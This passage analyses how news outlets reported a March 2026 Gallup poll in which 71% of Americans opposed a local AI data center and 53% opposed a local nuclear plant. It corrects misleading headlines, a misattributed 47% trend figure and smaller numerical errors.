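People liked warehouses better than data centers in all three surveys that included both: the Harvard–MIT survey, the Virginia experiment and ITIF's August poll. Warehouses are also large, and most of their customers live outside the neighborhood, so a general dislike of huge, plain buildings with distant customers can't explain the difference.

The evidence fits the idea that people resent a large facility when they expect their own town to get little from it. Size and distant customers alone don't explain the gap between data centers and nuclear plants, because a nuclear plant is also enormous and sends electricity to customers far away. Third Way's *What's in It for Me?* adds that people don't trust technology companies or the government to protect their interests, so promises of local benefits may not persuade them.

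### Explaining both sides of the gap

Most of these explanations are about data centers, but the gap also depends on opposition to nuclear plants, and nuclear power's recovery accounts for part of it. The gap is much larger among men than among women, mainly because women are more opposed to nuclear plants. Water use, a lack of local jobs and distrust of AI can't explain that difference between men and women on their own.

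How much people fear nuclear accidents and waste could explain the gap between opposition to data centers and opposition to nuclear plants. In the Virginia experiment, people thought about safety when they judged a nuclear plant and about the local economy when they judged a data center. People who consider nuclear power safe may therefore see a nuclear plant as a source of electricity with few drawbacks, and oppose it much less than a data center. People who consider it dangerous may oppose both. This is conjecture, but Gallup could test it by asking people how safe they think nuclear plants are and comparing the size of the gap across groups with different answers.

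The ranking itself has the strongest experimental support, since the Virginia researchers found it even when each person judged only one facility. Changes in wording provide some evidence that AI adds to the opposition, but not that it accounts for most of it. The evidence that low local benefits and quality of life matter is correlational, and the evidence that water, energy and pollution matter comes mostly from the reasons people give. Earlier questions in Gallup's interview may also have affected the answers, but that is a guess.

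One larger experiment could test most of these explanations together. Each person would read about one facility near their home. A computer would randomly choose whether it was a data center or a nuclear plant, how many permanent jobs it offered, how much water it used, how it would affect local electric bills and whether its main customer was an AI company. Comparing people who read about 500 jobs with people who read about 50 would measure the effect of jobs, because the other features would be about the same on average in both groups. If the data center was still much less popular than a nuclear plant with the same jobs, water use, effect on bills and customer, something else about data centers or nuclear plants would have to be the cause. If the two were about equally popular, those features would explain most of the gap.

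## Which descriptions of the poll in May 2026 were accurate

Gallup asked about a data center and a nuclear plant in separate questions. Much of the coverage in May 2026 combined the two results and reported that Americans would rather live near the nuclear plant. Other articles reported the finding accurately, and a few misstated the numbers.

### From the third paragraph to the headline

In Gallup's May 13 article about data centers, Jones discussed nuclear power in only two sentences, both in the third paragraph. The first describes the 53% who opposed a nuclear plant as "far less" than the 71% who opposed a data center, and the second gives the high point of opposition to a nuclear plant, 63%.

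The earliest reports stayed close to Gallup's account. The Washington Times (2026) repeated "far less" and the 63% figure on the same day. A day later, the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) called opposition to data centers "far greater" than opposition to nuclear construction.

On May 15, Fortune put the comparison in the headline of Gioino (2026), *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant*, whose full title ends with "by a lot." The Decoder ran nearly the same headline, as did Gizmodo with *Americans Would Rather Live by a Nuclear Power Plant*. Moneywise's *Americans say they would prefer living near a nuclear power plant* went further by claiming that people had stated this preference. The headline of TechRadar's *Not in my backyard* attributed the preference to "most Americans," although the article itself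 said only "many."

In The Verge, Bonifield (2026) wrote that people would prefer to live near a nuclear plant "according to Gallup," but Gallup had not claimed this. The article's headline, *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards*, did not mention nuclear power.

The Washington Post also covered the poll, and two technology sites that drew on its report described the finding differently. Tom's Hardware's *70% of Americans oppose data centers near their homes* credited the Post with the claim that "many of the respondents" would rather live near a nuclear plant. HotHardware wrote that "strikingly large majorities" said they would. Neither description was accurate, because Gallup didn't ask respondents which they would rather live near.

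Writers probably liked the comparison because it let readers judge the answer to a new question against a familiar one, and because it reversed the ranking many people would expect. Gioino opened with the Cold War and the "Duck and Cover" films once shown in schools, and called the nuclear figure perhaps the most surprising one in the survey. "Isn't that insane?" asked Wannie Park, the head of PADO AI, which manages energy for data centers.

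### Fortune's explanation

Gioino suggested that data centers bother people more because neighbors immediately notice the noise, the traffic, the utility bills and the falling water supply. A nuclear disaster is abstract to most people, and they have had decades to get used to nuclear plants, while data centers became common within a few years. Gioino thought fading memories of the Cold War might also contribute. Park blamed the industry for explaining itself badly, and compared the backlash to earlier fears that smart electricity meters would spy on people or cause cancer.

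Gallup's results by age partly fit the idea about memory, because people aged 55 and over were more opposed to the nuclear plant than younger adults. But the older group was also more opposed to the data center than to the plant, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

A bigger problem with the argument about visible effects is that few people live close enough to see them. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that only 23% of Americans thought there might be a data center near their home, including 8% who knew for sure. Data centers can raise electric bills for people who live far away, but their noise and traffic affect only people nearby.

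Gioino also wrote that Americans "now fear data centers more." But Gallup asked about opposition, and a person can be more afraid of a reactor and still be more opposed to a data center.

### "More Americans oppose a data center"

Some articles had misleading headlines but accurate text. Gizmodo explained in its first paragraph that more Americans oppose a data center near them than a nuclear plant. Government Technology's *Would you rather live by a nuclear power plant* had a forced choice as its title, but its text correctly gave the same finding about opposition.

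That statement matches what Gallup measured. The 18-point gap is more than twice the largest plausible margin of error, so "far less" and "far greater" are fair descriptions. Gioino's description of Americans as "more opposed" to the data center is also fair, since strong opposition was higher too.

The word "now", which both Gioino and Tom's Hardware used, is harder to justify because it implies that nuclear plants used to be the less popular of the two. Gallup has only one result for data centers, so it can't show whether the order changed. It probably did, because only 42% of voters opposed a nearby data center in Heatmap's August 2025 poll, and Gallup has never found less than 53% opposed to a local nuclear plant. But the two pollsters used different questions and answer options.

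### "Americans would rather live near a nuclear plant"

To report a preference, Gallup would have needed a forced-choice question or a table of how each person answered both questions. It has published neither, but the totals still limit what the preference could be. If everyone chose the facility they rated higher on Gallup's scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose," the result would depend on which answers to the two questions came from the same people. This table gives three possibilities.

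| How the two sets of answers fit together | Rated the nuclear plant higher (%) | Rated the data center higher (%) | Rated both the same (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As similar as possible | 43 | 0 | 55 |
| Unrelated | 45 | 24 | 27 |
| As favorable to the data center as possible | 48 | 50 | 0 |

The rows add up to less than 100% because some people had no opinion.

In the first row, the people who like one facility best also like the other best. For example, the 48% who strongly opposed the data center are made up of the 34% who strongly opposed the nuclear plant and another 14% who somewhat opposed it. In the second row, knowing a person's view of one facility doesn't help predict their view of the other, so the share who gave any pair of answers is the product of the two percentages.

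The third row shows the best case for the data center. In it, the 50% who had an opinion about the data center and didn't strongly oppose it all disliked the nuclear plant more. That includes 23% who somewhat opposed the data center and strongly opposed the plant. Another 48% strongly opposed the data center but not the plant.

So Gallup's totals allow an even split but make one very unlikely. The third row requires that nobody strongly opposed both facilities, and people who oppose one are probably more likely to oppose the other. In the first two rows the nuclear plant is far ahead, but only 43% to 45% of people rated it higher. It would have a majority if about a fifth of the people who rated the two equally also chose it. That seems likely, so the headlines may well be right about which facility a majority would choose.

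The Decoder ("Gallup poll finds"), The Verge ("according to Gallup") and Moneywise ("say they would prefer") were still wrong to present a preference for the nuclear plant as something people told a pollster. The preference is an inference from two figures. A writer who thinks the inference is sound can report both figures and add that they suggest this preference.

Even a correct inference from the poll would apply to building the two facilities, not to living near existing ones. TechRadar's phrase "would rather have" also makes the nuclear plant sound welcome, although 53% of respondents opposed it and at least 24% opposed both.

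The wording continued to appear after the coverage of Gallup's poll ended. In August, a blog post that passed on a social media post about Heatmap's poll had a title claiming that the public "would rather have" a nuclear plant. There is no sign that Heatmap asked anyone to choose between a nuclear plant and a data center, either.

### "Even at its peak"

The 63% is the highest opposition to local nuclear plants that Gallup found with one question, which it asked in six different years. Several writers left out at least part of that. Bonifield wrote that opposition to building nuclear plants topped out at 63% "even at its peak." Pluribus News called the 63% the "zenith" of opposition and dated it to 2001. Neither mentioned that the figure comes from one question, and Gallup found 73% opposed when it asked an older question in 1986. The 2001 date is also incomplete, because Gallup found 63%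 again in 2005.

The Decoder and Gioino did better by adding that opposition had never been above 63% since 2001. This is true, but like the sentence by Jones that they were following, it makes the record sound continuous. None of the three mentions that Gallup has no readings from 2008 to 2025.

The Washington Times described the 63% as opposition to "nuclear energy," but the figure is for a plant in people's own area.

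Gioino also wrote that data centers "blew past that ceiling." Opposition to data centers was probably above it, but the difference is not much larger than its margin of error, so the phrase overstates it. It would be accurate to say that opposition to data centers was higher than opposition to nuclear plants in any of the six years when Gallup asked about them.

### Less welcome in practice

The poll asked about hypothetical buildings, so it can't establish whether communities treat real data center proposals worse than real nuclear ones. Coverage of the poll suggested that they do. Tom's Hardware said in its headline that data centers are "now less popular than nuclear power plants," and articles often moved from the percentages to protests and canceled projects.

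Real data centers have met resistance. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. By mid-May, according to Gioino, 69 American jurisdictions had enacted moratoriums on building data centers. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an analysis of hundreds of local government meetings in which 90% of public comments opposed new projects. A few opponents have turned to violence. Tom's Hardware reported that someone in Indiana fired 13 shots at a politician's home and left a sign reading "NO DATA CENTER."

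These figures exaggerate public opposition in some ways. People who are angry about a project are more likely to speak at a meeting than people who are content with it, so the 90% can't represent the whole town. The 75 projects are also only about 5% of the 1,500 or more data centers in development, although the two counts come from different organizations and may define a project differently.

Local opposition isn't the only reason projects fail. Tom's Hardware reported in *Survey shows that nearly half of Americans don't want new data centers* that developers had delayed or canceled around half of announced projects, often because of money or a shortage of parts such as transformers. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, agreed that community opposition was halting projects, but considered old power grids and slow grid connections a far greater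 risk to the industry. Park also told Gioino that developers who can't build in one place move on to another.

Officials don't always side with opponents. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed an 18-month moratorium and gave jobs as a reason, according to Bonifield.

The larger problem is that there is little to compare these cases with. Companies have proposed so few nuclear plants at new sites that the list would be short even if residents fought every one. Some recent nuclear projects are restarts, such as the mothballed plants Clark and Halsey mention that are coming back into service to power data centers. People in those towns have already lived beside a reactor, so their acceptance of its return doesn't show that a town would accept its first.

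Surveys of people who live near reactors have the same limitation. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, paid for the 2009 survey in which most people near nuclear plants said they would accept another reactor. The result may be right, but some of those neighbors worked at the plants or benefited from the taxes the plants paid.

The 2009 survey suggests that people who live near nuclear plants come to support them. The Pew Research Center finding that Axios cited, from an April 2026 poll, gives no sign that the same happens with data centers. But the two surveys are 17 years apart and used different questions.

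It is accurate to write that data centers are less popular than nuclear plants in polls, and that many data center projects have met local resistance. Whether they meet more resistance than nuclear projects would is unknown. A fair test would compare how often residents of similar towns organized against each kind of project and how often they stopped it, but too few new nuclear plants have been proposed to do this yet.

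### The 47% that Gallup never found

The plainest error in the coverage is in TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*, where Thubron wrote that opposition in Gallup's survey was 70%, up from 47% in late 2025. The Gallup topline has no figure for late 2025, because Gallup first asked the question in March 2026.

The 47% comes from a survey of 4,000 U.S. residents that the research company Ipsos conducted for the real estate company Redfin in November 2025. Redfin's *Nearly Half of Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Neighborhoods* reported that 47% were opposed and 38% were in favor. Tom's Hardware correctly credited that survey to Ipsos and Redfin when it covered it. But its article on Gallup's poll called the result "a massive jump" from the 47% and didn't mention that the earlier figure came from another pollster. HotHardware also presented the two numbers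 as a trend. Thubron's TechSpot article, which was mainly about Heatmap's May survey, attributed both figures to Gallup. It cites no source for the 47%, but Thubron may have relied on one of the other two articles.

Ipsos's repeat of its question in May 2026 shows how misleading the combination is. Inman (2026), a real estate news site, reported 53% opposed and 34% in favor. The table's last column leaves out people who took no side.

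| Survey | Oppose (%) | Favor (%) | Opposed, of those who took a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Redfin, November 2025 | 47 | 38 | 55 |
| Gallup, March 2026 | 71 | 27 | 72 |
| Ipsos for Redfin, May 2026 | 53 | 34 | 61 |

If these were three readings of the same thing, opposition would have risen by 24 points in four months and then fallen by 18 in two. Every other series of polls shows it rising in the spring of 2026. The sensible reading is that the Ipsos question produces lower opposition than Gallup's, and that opposition on the Ipsos question rose by 6 points in six months. (Inman calls this a change from a year earlier, but also gives November 2025 as the date of the first survey.)

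The share who took no side, 15% in the first Ipsos survey and 3% in Gallup's, explains part of the difference between the two pollsters. It can't explain all of the difference, because among people who took a side, opposition was still 11 points higher in Gallup's poll than in the later Ipsos survey. Ipsos also asked about people's "neighborhood," and about apartment complexes and mixed-use developments as well as data centers. Asking about a closer location should increase opposition, so it doesn't help explain why Ipsos found less.

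Opposition to data centers did grow quickly, but the error greatly exaggerates the speed and attributes to Gallup a trend it doesn't have. Thubron's article also includes a correct trend, from Heatmap's polls, but misdescribes one number. It says support fell by 49 points, which is impossible because support started at 43%. The figure must refer to support minus opposition.

### Smaller mistakes

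Gallup found that 27% of people favored a local data center, 7% strongly and 20% somewhat. TechRadar incorrectly gave total support as 20%, including the 7% who were strongly in favor. Gallup also found that 70% worried a great deal or a fair amount about the environmental impact of data centers, and 16% worried only a little. TechRadar reported the 70% as the share who worried "to some degree," but that share was 86%.

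Reports of opponents' reasons contain similar errors. Gioino wrote that one in five opponents cited higher utility bills, but that figure covers the cost of living as a whole. Pluribus News gives 15% for utility bills alone. Bonifield called resource use the "top concern" of half the opponents, but people could name several reasons and Gallup didn't ask them to rank any.

None of these mistakes affects the comparison with nuclear plants, which takes only one sentence to report correctly:

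*In a Gallup poll of 1,000 U.S. adults in March 2026, 71% opposed building an AI data center in their area and 53% opposed building a nuclear power plant there.*

A writer describing the trend can also say that opposition to a local nuclear plant was between 53% and 63% in the six years when Gallup asked about it, from 2001 to 2007 and in 2026. "More Americans oppose a local AI data center than a local nuclear plant" would be a short, accurate headline.
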